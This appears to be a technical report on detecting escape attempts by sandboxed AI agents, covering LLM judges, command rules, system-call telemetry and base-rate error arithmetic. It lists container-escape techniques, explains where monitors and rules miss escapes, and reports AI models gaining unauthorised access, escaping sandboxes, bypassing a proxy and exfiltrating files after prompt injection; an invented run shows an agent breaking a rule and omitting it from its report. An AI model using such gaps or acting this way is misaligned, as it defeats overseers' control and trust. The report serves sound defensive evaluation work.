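# Automated judges, rules and system telemetry for labelling escape attempts in AI agent transcripts

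## What an escape-attempt detector reads and what its errors mean

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model generates an action, such as a shell command, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Developers and evaluators usually keep agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, processes and networks an agent can reach. An escape attempt is an action by which an agent tries to reach something outside its sandbox. People who test agents at scale want to know how often this happens, but they record far more runs (a run is one agent's attempt at one task) than anyone can read, so they leave most of the labelling to detectors. A detector is any automatic procedure that labels a run, or a single action in it, as an escape attempt or not. When real attempts are rare, even a detector with a small error rate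 can produce more wrong labels than there are real attempts.

### The records a run leaves behind

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also runs outside and sends commands in at the model's request, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Only tool actions, such as running code, happen inside. AISI describes isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can reach the underlying machine) and network (which outside systems it can contact). A sandbox can be strict on one axis and permissive on another, so what counts as "outside" depends on the set-up.

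The transcript is the stored record of a run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what these records can hold: prompts, the model's replies, its reasoning where the developer exposes it, its tool calls and their outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Some also hold sandbox events such as file operations and network requests, but a transcript mostly covers what passed through the agent's tool interface. If an agent writes and runs a script, the transcript contains the script's text, the command that started it and whatever it printed, but not which files it opened or which addresses it contacted, unless the script printed those too.

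Telemetry supplies some of what is missing. The operating system or the network makes these records outside the agent's own account, and they mainly cover connections and system calls (a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or start a process). *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects them with eBPF, a mechanism for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The records leave what the paper calls a "semantic gap", because an agent that writes a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one can produce the same kinds of system call. The two cases differ in the request and the reasoning, which are in the transcript.

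Matching the two records gets harder when an action takes effect late. An agent can schedule a job that the system runs hours after the agent has exited. The transcript then shows only the scheduling, while ordinary system records show the job running but don't link it to the exchange that caused it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach a label to the files and connections that an agent touches, so that the link remains after the agent exits. Their tool traced two staged attacks back to the originating exchange, but they have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or fail to spread.

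What a detector can see also depends on where its recorder runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that when the company put one of its agent products inside a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer inspect it, because the isolation that confined the agent also blocked the software. The article also describes a case in which hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which the network filter had to allow for the product to work, so a list of destinations would have shown nothing unusual.

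### Looking, trying, getting out, using

The phrase "escape attempt" can cover at least four things: looking for a way out, trying one, getting out, and using what lies outside. A detector that is good at finding one may be useless for finding another.

Agents can easily inspect the environment they run in. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out what it could about its own deployment. From network settings, certificates and an interface that AISI had left open to it, the agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the employee operating it, and a timeline of AISI's research. An agent might make the same inspection to prepare an escape or to find out why a software package won't install. In a later round, the agent bypassed a proxy that AISI had added to hide the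 institute's identity, and it is hard to say whether that was still only inspection.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures successful escapes. Its benchmark puts an agent in a container, a common and fairly light kind of sandbox, and tells it to escape. The agent succeeds if it returns a string from a file on the host machine, outside the container. This criterion is clear, but it gives a serious failed attempt the same score as no attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs on tasks of middle difficulty, and any serious attempts in the other 60% went uncounted. (Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated the public tasks.) The string also doesn't show how the agent escaped. The team found four unintended escape routes while building the benchmark, and it reads the transcripts of successful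 escapes to catch more.

An agent can reach systems outside its test environment without escaping from it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had left internet access open, so the models had no boundary to break. A detector that looks for broken boundaries would not flag any of these incidents.

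Anthropic then searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It counted an escape only where a model exploited a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems that should have been closed to it, and it found none in evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used. The real-time classifier it built in the same weeks covers more behavior, including aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. The narrower definition suits a count and the wider one suits an alarm, but they would give different rates on the same runs.

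### Three ways to detect

A judge is a language model that reads a transcript and labels or scores it against written instructions. Its advantage over a simple pattern is that it can assess a command in light of the task and the agent's stated reason for running it. It also has faults that a pattern does not. Dubois and colleagues report that judges sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, and sometimes cite content that is not there. They advise asking the judge for an explanation and a citation of the relevant passage, and repeating the validation whenever the judge model changes.

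A rule is a fixed pattern or condition that flags a command, file path, address or system call. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they match only what they specify. When Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for a few phrases that signal refusal, they found some refusals but missed others that used different words. A looser pattern catches more variants but also flags more innocent runs. This is a problem for detecting escape attempts because denied permissions and failed connections are common in ordinary software work.

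Telemetry provides evidence that a detector must interpret, for example with a rule over system calls or a judge that reads a summary of them. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, links system events to model output using process ancestry, closeness in time and matching text, then passes the joined record to a second language model. In one staged attack, it merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. This demonstration on a known attack does not provide an estimate of how often the method errs.

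### From record to rate

Whatever the detector reads, the steps to a published number are much the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write them down formally. A detector gives the record $\tau$ of a run a score $f(\tau)$, and the label is positive when the score reaches a threshold $\theta$:

$$\hat{y}_\theta(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } f(\tau) \ge \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

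The reported rate is the number of positive labels divided by the number of runs. A plain rule scores each run as a match or no match. A judge might return a grade from 0 to 10, or a verdict on each step, which the evaluator must combine into one score for the run. One monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested scores every step, and they used the highest step score as the score for the whole trace. With this method, longer runs have more chances to be flagged. If the detector wrongly flags one clean action in 1,000, and a run has 50 actions, about 5% of clean runs will be flagged, assuming the errors are independent.

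For their main results, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes setting it from the scores of benign runs alone, which caps the share of benign runs flagged, however common misuse is. Coarse scores limit both approaches. If a judge gives its top grade to one benign run in 200, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 0.5% of benign runs.

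### A worked example

Testing a detector requires ground truth, the label that the tester treats as correct. Sensitivity is the share of real attempts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of runs without an attempt that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a real attempt, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that contain one. With base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$,

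$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Take 100,000 runs, of which 100 contain a real attempt, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Real attempt | No attempt | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 1,089 runs, of which 90 are real attempts, so its precision is about 8%. An evaluator who reports the share of flagged runs as the attempt rate will report 1.09% when the true rate is 0.1%. Raising sensitivity until the detector caught all 100 attempts would increase precision to only 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 47%.

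Comparisons between agents also become less reliable. If a second agent attempts escape twice as often as the first, in 200 of 100,000 runs, the same detector flags 1.18% of its runs, compared with 1.09% for the first. A slight increase in the judge's tendency to flag runs could produce that difference by itself.

### The base-rate argument

This reasoning comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in computer records. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson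 expected people to ignore the alarm by that point. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% while keeping the rate at 1 in 100,000 reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. He concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms.

He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. He also assumed a unit of counting, treating ten audit records as one event, and noted that other detectors and intrusions might call for other units. The same choice arises with agents, where a false-positive rate per action is quite different from a rate per run.

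Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on agent records. Their detectors look for hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in tool output, so the figures don't estimate how well escape detectors perform, but the same arithmetic applies. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a 0.879 chance of scoring a random attacked session above a random clean one, which is respectable by the usual measure. When 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates and one attack per thousand sessions, the formula gives a precision of roughly 0.4%.

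Precision also depended on the mix of clean sessions. At the 2% attack share, it ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks) changed. Software work in a sandbox probably contains many hard negatives, since ordinary debugging involves a lot of exploring the system. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment with a different mix. A benchmark in which every agent is told to escape can test sensitivity, but it has hardly any clean runs for estimating the false-positive rate.

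### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows a detector's error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With apparent rate $a$, it amounts to

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. Lee and colleagues also show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and too low when it is above. For the detector in the example, this threshold is 9.1%.

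The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either can change the result a lot. Had the evaluator measured the false-positive rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the true rate. A measurement of 1.1% would make it negative. By the ordinary formula for sampling error, measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 clean runs with trustworthy labels. The error rates from the labelled sample must also hold for the runs being counted, and Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds fixed on one set of tools failed when agents used unfamiliar tools.

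Low sensitivity causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a commercial system that had a sensitivity of around 20% and flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can recover the true rate from zero flags, and the paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate. It adds that any rate from a judge this insensitive is an undercount, but that holds only when false flags are fewer than missed attempts. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the raw rate is too high whenever fewer than about 1.2% of runs contain a real attempt. The paper's point about zeros also applies to Anthropic's search, where finding no escapes is reassuring only to the extent that the company's monitors would have caught one.

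Sensitivity is also the harder of the two error rates to measure on real runs. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged runs, but the misses are among the unflagged runs, which nobody had a reason to read. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling those as well. In the example, ten of the 98,911 unflagged runs contain real attempts, so a reviewer who picks transcripts at random would read almost 10,000 for each miss. To reduce the reading when a behaviour is rare, they suggest running a broader detector first and labelling by hand what it flags, though this finds only the attempts that the broader detector catches.

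## How command rules and system-call records flag an escape attempt

Most actions an agent would need for an escape are also part of ordinary system administration, so whoever writes a rule for command text or telemetry has to decide in advance which uses to flag.

### From a tool call to a flag

Suppose a sandboxed agent is allowed to contact only one package index, and an evaluator wants a rule that flags commands aimed at any other address. The first step is to parse the tool call, which in most transcripts is a structured entry with the tool's name and arguments. A shell tool's argument is a command line that can hold several commands, so the parser splits it into separate commands, each with a program name and its own arguments. A file-writing tool's argument may be a whole script, and the evaluator has to decide whether the rule should search that too.

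The next step, normalisation, converts different spellings of the same thing to one form, so the rule doesn't need a separate pattern for each. For example, it expands a relative path to a full path and reduces a web address to its domain. It can't add information missing from the text, such as an address that a script reads from a configuration file.

The rule then checks the result against its pattern, in this case a program that opens network connections together with an address outside the allowlist (the list of permitted addresses). Exceptions remove known innocent cases, such as the address of the evaluation's own logging server. Each remaining match gets a severity, and the evaluator sets the rule's threshold, which is the lowest severity that counts as a positive label.

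Falco, an open-source security tool, applies rules with the same parts to system calls instead of command text. An example rule in Falco's documentation combines three conditions: a new process has started, it is inside a container, and the program is the bash shell. The first two are macros, named conditions that other rules can reuse. The rule also has a priority, "warning", and an output template with fields for the user, container, parent process and command line. A match might be worth investigating on a web server that never needs a shell, but it means almost nothing in an agent's run, because agents use shells all the time.

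A rule's exceptions can matter more than its pattern. Falco's *Default Rules* include one that flags SSH connections (a common form of remote login) to any host outside an allowed list. Its description warns that the rule "absolutely requires profiling your environment beforehand" and that network rules can be noisy. Falco shipped the rule disabled in version 0.36. Because evaluators build the sandbox's network, they are better placed than most companies to write such a list. But the list has to contain the hosts the agent *should* reach. If the evaluator copies it from what the network permits, the rule won't flag connections allowed by a misconfiguration, such as the kind behind the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026.

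Severity is also the rule writer's judgement. Elastic, a security software company, publishes two rules for related settings of one kernel feature and describes the danger in nearly identical terms. It rates *Potential Container Escape via Modified release_agent File* as medium severity and *Potential Container Escape via Modified notify_on_release File* as high. An evaluator who counted only high-severity matches would leave out matches to the first rule.

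### Patterns for leaving a container

Many security tools take their categories from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The relevant entry, MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021), covers breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the machine underneath. Its examples include:

- mounting the host's file system inside a container;
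- using a privileged container, one that keeps most of the host's powers, to run commands on the host or load a module into its kernel;
- abusing system calls, including ones that change namespaces, the divisions in the kernel that give each container its own view of files, processes and networks;
- using a management socket, the interface through which programs tell the container software to start and stop containers.

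Falco attaches the same catalogue number, T1611, to its own rules for container escapes.

The category covers only escapes to the host. An agent can also leave the sandbox by reaching an outside server through a gap in the network filter, so an evaluator needs patterns for network addresses too. The simplest is a search for any public address, which evaluators can run over stored transcripts after an incident.

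| Class of action | What a rule matches in the command text | What telemetry records | Ordinary work that also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the container's control interface | The socket's path or the name of a container-management program | A connection to the socket, or a new container in the container software's log | Building and testing a container image |
| Mounting host storage | A mount command, or a configuration that names a host folder | A mount system call, or a new container with a host folder attached | Giving a test container access to a data folder |
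| Changing namespaces | The name of a program that creates or enters a namespace | The system call itself | Browsers and build tools that isolate their own processes |
| Contacting an address outside the allowlist | The address or domain | An attempted connection, or a request that a proxy refused | Fetching a software package from an unlisted mirror |

### Where telemetry comes from

No single log covers all four classes. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) takes system calls from the Linux audit system, new containers and the host folders attached to them from the container software, and similar requests from Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. If an agent asks the container software to start a second container, the agent's own system calls may show only a local connection, while the container software's log records the request.

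Newer tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. By default Tetragon, an open-source example, records when each program starts and exits, along with its arguments, parent process and capabilities (separate administrator powers that Linux grants to a process). To observe other kernel calls, the operator must write a policy that names them. A count of zero namespace changes is therefore weak evidence that none happened, unless somebody checked that the policy covered them. Tetragon also filters events inside the kernel, so it has less data to copy out. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists this copying as one source of overhead in older audit systems. The paper's own eBPF tool slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

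A count of escape attempts can miss some if the tool doesn't record failed operations. The tool by Cui and colleagues updates its record only after an operation succeeds, so that a refused read doesn't create a false link between a process and a file. This suits tracing where data went, but it leaves no record when an agent tries to read a host file and the kernel refuses, which most definitions would count as an attempt. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used strace, an older tool that logs each system call with its result, so a refused connection appears with an error code. A network proxy, a server that all of the sandbox's traffic must pass through, can also log refused requests. It records the destination but usually not the process that made the request, and it can't read encrypted content unless the operator has set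 it up to decrypt the traffic.

### Tying an event to the agent

A system call is evidence about an agent only if the evaluator can show that the agent caused it. King and colleagues gave each session its own container and its own copy of strace, attached to the container's first process. Every process the agent starts descends from that one, so every event in the log belongs to that session. They checked this with 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found that none of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag. The method doesn't cover agents that run directly on a shared machine, agents that were already running when recording began, or agents built into desktop applications.

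Linking an event to a particular tool call is harder, and King and colleagues leave it as an open problem. A framework such as Inspect sends each command into the sandbox, so it can log when the command started and finished. An evaluator can then assign the system calls in between to that command. This stops working if the agent leaves a process running in the background or issues two commands at once.

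AgentSight, the tool by Zheng and colleagues, instead reads the model's replies as they pass through the computer's encryption library and matches them to kernel events by process ancestry, timing and text. The time window is only 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply. If a long build opens a connection minutes after the reply that started it, only process ancestry and perhaps matching text connect the two.

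The process family tree doesn't link an agent to an unrelated process that later reads a file the agent wrote. Cui and colleagues add this link by marking any file the agent writes to and any process that then reads it. When a marked process exits, they also mark its parent. They intend this method to include too much rather than too little, and they say that a mark doesn't prove that any data moved. An escape detector that uses these marks can therefore attribute an unrelated program's actions to the agent because the program read a file the agent had edited.

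### From several events to one alert

A single system call is often too common to justify an alert, so many detectors look for a sequence. One of MITRE's analytics for Linux looks for an unusual system call by a process in a container, followed by a new process on the host. If the call happens at time $t_1$ and the host process starts at $t_2$, the condition is

$$0 \le t_2 - t_1 \le W,$$

where $W$ is a time window, for which MITRE gives 60 seconds as an example. Timing alone is weak evidence on a busy machine. If the host starts unrelated processes at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute, the chance that at least one falls inside the window is $1 - e^{-\lambda W}$, with $W$ in minutes. At two processes per minute and a window of one minute, this is 86%. The detector needs a further link, such as evidence that the host process came from the container.

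An alert that requires both events in sequence finds successful escapes but misses failed attempts, because the second event happens only if the agent got out. An evaluator who wants to count all attempts has to alert on the first event alone and accept more false positives.

MITRE leaves several settings to each site, including the length of the window, the host folders that containers may use, the system calls that are normal there and the expected number of privileged containers, so two evaluators could both follow the strategy and report different rates for the same runs.

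### Commands that never ran, calls without a reason

A rule that matches command text can flag an action that never happened. An agent may search the documentation for the name of the management socket, write a script and never run it, or issue a command that fails before reaching the part that matched. Telemetry rules out most of these cases because it has no record of the relevant system call. But it doesn't record why the agent acted, so a namespace change can look the same whether a browser is isolating its own pages or a program is attacking the kernel.

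King and colleagues measured how much transcripts and system calls each help detect attacks. They collected 4,047 sessions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 used tools. Some sessions contained planted attacks. They then trained or prompted ten detectors on the transcript side, the system-call side, or both, and measured the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log, transcript-side detectors averaged 0.586 and system-call detectors 0.976, because the transcript showed neither the reading nor the writing. When planted text in a retrieved document altered the agent's answer, transcript-side detectors did better, averaging 0.906 against 0.703. Using both was best for 11 of the 12 attack types, although some margins were tiny.

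How to combine command rules with system-call records depends on whether missed attempts or false positives are worse. Flagging a run when either source matches raises sensitivity but adds the false positives of both. Requiring both to match excludes commands that never ran, but it also misses attempts made by a script whose text doesn't name its target. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a telemetry detector for unauthorised agents on company computers, likewise attributes the detector's coverage to several kinds of evidence and its confidence to their agreement.

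### Why ordinary administration sets off alarms

Rule writers know that their patterns match legitimate work. The notes to Elastic's rule *Docker Release File Creation* list administrators, scheduled maintenance scripts and developers testing container features as likely sources of false positives. They recommend exceptions for known scripts and suggest more lenient thresholds for development environments. Neither remedy suits agents very well. An agent writes new scripts in every run, so few are known in advance, and a sandbox for testing coding agents is a development environment, so the lenient thresholds would apply to all of it.

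King and colleagues adapted Falco's default rules to their recordings, leaving out those that needed information they hadn't collected, and labelled a session malicious if any rule matched. Every session matched at least one rule, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate were both 100%. The rule for reading sensitive files matched every session, clean or attacked, and the rule for starting a shell matched 99.3% of clean sessions and 99.2% of attacked ones. Most matches were unrelated to the tasks, because the agent program itself starts shells to run its tools, opens account files while loading software libraries, and writes hidden temporary files. Falco's rules were written for servers, where such events are unusual.

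Counting how many different rules matched was hardly better, scoring about 0.57 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. One of the few rules that distinguished attacked sessions from clean ones looked for connections to non-standard ports. It matched 13.4% of attacked sessions and 4.6% of clean ones. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, about 0.3% of that rule's flags would be correct.

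*the behavioral detection that made us fail in 33 to 33 coin*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a developer of a monitor for agents, reports a similar experience with a rule written to detect attempts to gain administrator rights. The rule matches writes to system folders, commands run with administrator powers, and files that keep a program active after a restart. The developer tested it on SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of agent episodes, where it matched 33 of the 44 episodes labelled harmful and 33 of the 43 labelled benign.

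The monitor as a whole blocked 22 of the harmful episodes (50.0%) and 21 of the benign ones (48.8%). After the developer demoted the rules on dual-use actions, which can have innocent or harmful purposes, it blocked four harmful episodes (9.1%) and two benign ones (4.7%). The gap between the groups widened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points, but with so few episodes blocked, chance could easily account for the difference. The developer also tried fourteen other measurements of behaviour on 40 episodes that the rule had flagged. Twelve were usable, and the best performed close to chance.

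This is one author's unreviewed result on 87 episodes. The post goes too far when it concludes that watching behaviour is a dead end, and it also concedes that only one rule failed. The labels are a further limitation, because a harmful episode isn't necessarily an escape attempt. An agent can sabotage its own project without touching anything outside the sandbox, and an escape detector should ignore that episode. SLEIGHT-Bench is also a general collection that wasn't built around administrator rights, and it contains no network actions. The 50.0% is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity to escape attempts. The 48.8% is more informative because it shows how often such rules interrupt harmless work. In a separate test, the developer found that the rule also matched all 51 ordinary administration commands.

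### What fixed lists leave out

Rules produce false negatives because a list can only include actions that somebody has thought of. Anthropic writes that more capable models are more likely to reach their goals by routes their developers didn't foresee, past "restrictions nobody thought to write down". It also writes that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to get a task done. Marchand and colleagues found four unintended escape routes in their own benchmark that even specialists in container escapes hadn't foreseen. A list that worked on last year's agents may miss more of what this year's agents do, and the reported rate would then fall even if agents tried to escape just as often.

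King and colleagues measured this problem in a neighbouring field. They ran a scanner from the network company Cisco, which searches the descriptions of an agent's tools for known forms of malicious instruction, on 731 sessions in which a tampered tool had carried out its attack. It caught 116 of them (15.9%). Some of the missed attacks used different wording, and others changed what the tool did without changing its description. The percentage doesn't carry over to escape rules, because the scanner reads tool descriptions before a run rather than commands during one. But both causes of missed attacks also apply to escape rules, because an agent can word the same action in many ways, and a command can start a program whose name doesn't reveal what it does.

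An allowlist flags everything that isn't on it, so it catches destinations nobody anticipated. The LessWrong developer tried a version of this, a strict boundary around what the agent could do. False alarms dropped to zero, but all 54 harmful goals in the test stayed inside the boundary and went undetected. This is discouraging for detecting harm in general, but it matters less for escape attempts, since an agent that stays inside a correctly drawn boundary isn't trying to leave. The risk is that the boundary is drawn too widely. Anthropic's network filter, for example, had to permit the company's own service, and stolen files left that way.

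### Learning what is normal, and the error rates so far

Instead of listing bad actions, a detector can record normal ones and flag departures from them. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues introduced this approach for system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the short sequences of system calls a program normally makes, so that a sequence missing from the record could signal an intrusion. This suits a program that does the same job every day, but an agent may compile software in one run and analyse a spreadsheet in the next, so its normal behaviour is much broader. In King and colleagues' data, the median clean and attacked sessions looked alike on the system-call features that mattered most, and the two groups separated only in roughly the top tenth of values. Detectors that learned from the raw sequence of calls did worse than those that used summary counts.

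Trained detectors did far better than Falco's default rules. Using only system calls, they scored between 0.733 and 0.922 on families of attack that were not in their training data. But detectors may partly learn features of the agent program instead of the attack. When King and colleagues switched to a different model and agent program, one detector that used both kinds of record scored only 0.662. They traced the failure to a count of temporary files, which had never been zero in the original sessions but was zero in 57% of the new ones.

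Their labels probably also make the detectors look more accurate than they are. A session counted as attacked only if the planted attack left a recognisable trace in the recordings, so most attacks without such a trace went into the negative group. None of the 12 attack types is an escape. King and colleagues treated containment as out of scope, and the Falco rules they left out include those on kernel modules and capabilities, which cover some of the likelier signs of an escape. No published study appears to report the sensitivity and false-positive rate of telemetry for detecting escape attempts by AI agents.

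Smaller tests bound the false-positive rate only loosely. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* flagged none of nine benign episodes, but the true rate could still be as high as 28% (at 95% confidence). An earlier version flagged one of the nine because it treated any process that inherited a certain setting as connected to a language model. The developers fixed this, and the paper acknowledges that the episode is no longer a fair test.

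For rules on single actions, *SWE-BENIGN* offers a larger sample of 4,000 harmless tool calls from real coding sessions in which the agent could act without asking permission. The sample contains no escape attempts, so it can't be used to measure sensitivity. A rule that flagged none of the 4,000 calls would have a false-positive rate below about 0.075% per action, at 95% confidence. It could still falsely flag up to almost 4% of clean runs of 50 actions.

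## How a language-model judge labels a transcript

A judge, unlike a command rule or a system-call record, can consider what the agent's instructions allowed and what the agent knew, but only if the evaluator supplies that information. Marchand and colleagues checked the runs in their container-escape benchmark with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for building such judges. According to NIST, the US standards agency, AISI built Inspect Scout with the developer Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes both model-based detectors and detectors based on fixed patterns.

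### From a stored run to a prompt

The evaluator first selects the transcripts, for example by task, by model or by how the run ended. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues keep only completed runs. This filter can discard escape attempts, because an attempt can crash the sandbox, and the run is removed if the crash ends it with an error. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models a larger token budget, the sandbox had stopped responding in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failed runs.

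Scout then turns the messages into numbered text, including tool calls, their outputs and any visible reasoning. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, it leaves out system messages by default. These contain the developer's standing instructions to the agent and often state the sandbox's rules, so an evaluator who accepts the defaults may ask about rules that the judge was not given. Evaluators can avoid this by switching the filter off or putting the rules in the question. Scout can build the question from a run's stored metadata, so each task can have its own list of permitted addresses.

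Scout's default prompt describes the model as an expert in transcript analysis and includes the transcript between marked opening and closing lines. The question follows, with a request for an explanation that cites message numbers. The prompt also specifies the form of the response's last line, such as "yes" or "no", and Scout reads the label from that line. Scout turns the cited numbers into links, which help a reviewer find the evidence but don't establish that a message supports the label. An evaluator can also ask for exact quotations and search the transcript for them. This exposes invented quotations, but it doesn't show whether the model misread a real one.

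The question given to the judge contains most of the label's definition, so it usually needs more than a sentence. Meridian Labs illustrates Scout with a short question about reward hacking (completing a task in a way the user didn't intend) but says it isn't a good prompt. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every label and giving examples of what does and doesn't qualify. After reading the output of a judge that looked for refusals, they had to add a clause to their own definition to cover agents that abandon a task by claiming it can't be solved. An escape judge needs similar clauses for borderline actions, such as reading network settings or retrying a blocked download.

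### One transcript, two questions

In an invented run, an agent has to make a software project's tests pass. Its system message allows it to download packages only from an internal index. In message 2 the agent looks there for a missing package and doesn't find it. In message 4 it tries the public index, and the connection fails. In message 6 it notes in its reasoning that the instructions permit only the internal index, but that a mirror (a copy of the public index on another server) should be harmless. It tries one, and that connection fails too. The agent then writes a small replacement for the package. In its final reply, it says only that the tests pass.

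One evaluator asks, "Did the agent try to leave?" Another asks, "Did it knowingly break a stated boundary?" Both wordings need tightening before a judge can apply them. "Leave" might mean contacting any outside system or only breaking out of the container. "Break" might exclude both connections, since neither succeeded. Suppose the instructions settle this by counting any try at reaching an outside system, whether or not it works. A judge that followed them exactly would then give these labels:

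| What the judge receives | Did the agent try to leave? | Did it knowingly break a stated boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Yes (messages 4 and 6) | No, because no rule is in view |
| Actions and the sandbox's rules | Yes (messages 4 and 6) | Unclear: the agent received the rule, but nothing shows that it took it into account |
| Actions and reasoning, as in Scout's defaults | Yes (messages 4 and 6) | Probably yes (message 6), but only on the agent's own account of the rule |
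| Actions, reasoning and rules | Yes (messages 4 and 6) | Yes (message 6) |

The answer about leaving is the same in every row, but the answer about a stated boundary depends on what the evaluator put in the prompt. It also depends on what the agent was authorised to do. If the rules had permitted public downloads, the agent would still have tried to reach an outside system, but it would not have crossed a boundary, even though it believed it was crossing one.

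If the judge is asked whether an agent left its environment, it counts honest mistakes and authorised connections along with deliberate attempts. Asking whether the agent crossed a stated boundary leaves out agents that exploit a flaw no rule covers. This second question also favours agents whose developers hide the agents' reasoning. The judge then has less evidence of what the agents knew, so two agents that behave identically could receive different rates.

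Scout allows a structured answer with several fields, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two labels in advance. One field can record whether the agent tried to reach an outside system, another which rule applied, and a third the evidence that the agent knew about the rule. The evaluator can then derive either label from these fields. Dubois and colleagues leave open whether a judge becomes less accurate when it looks for several things at once.

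### What the judge sees and what the evaluator asks

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran an experiment that separates the contents of the prompt from the question. The runs come from a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent follows a written refund procedure. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs by copying correct ones and inserting one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. He tested these together with 100 clean runs. Because he made the faults himself, he knew the right label for every run without asking human reviewers.

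In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the clean original. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so these flags are not evidence that it detected the faults. Mohammadi therefore reports the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged, which is zero for this judge.

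He then varied the view and the question separately, using one model with 14 billion parameters. For the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, the differences were:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Saw every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps, but its results also depended on what it was asked to assess. When it saw every step and was asked to assess only the reply, it caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool. A judge could also miss the problem in the invented run above. The agent's final reply doesn't mention the failed connections, so a judge asked whether the agent did its job properly might see them and still label the run clean.

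A judge told to check each step can still miss other errors. In 50 faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply. The judge missed the fault in 41 of them. In 11 of those 41, it identified the invented sentence in its explanation but accepted it, so a judge can cite the right passage and still assign the wrong label.

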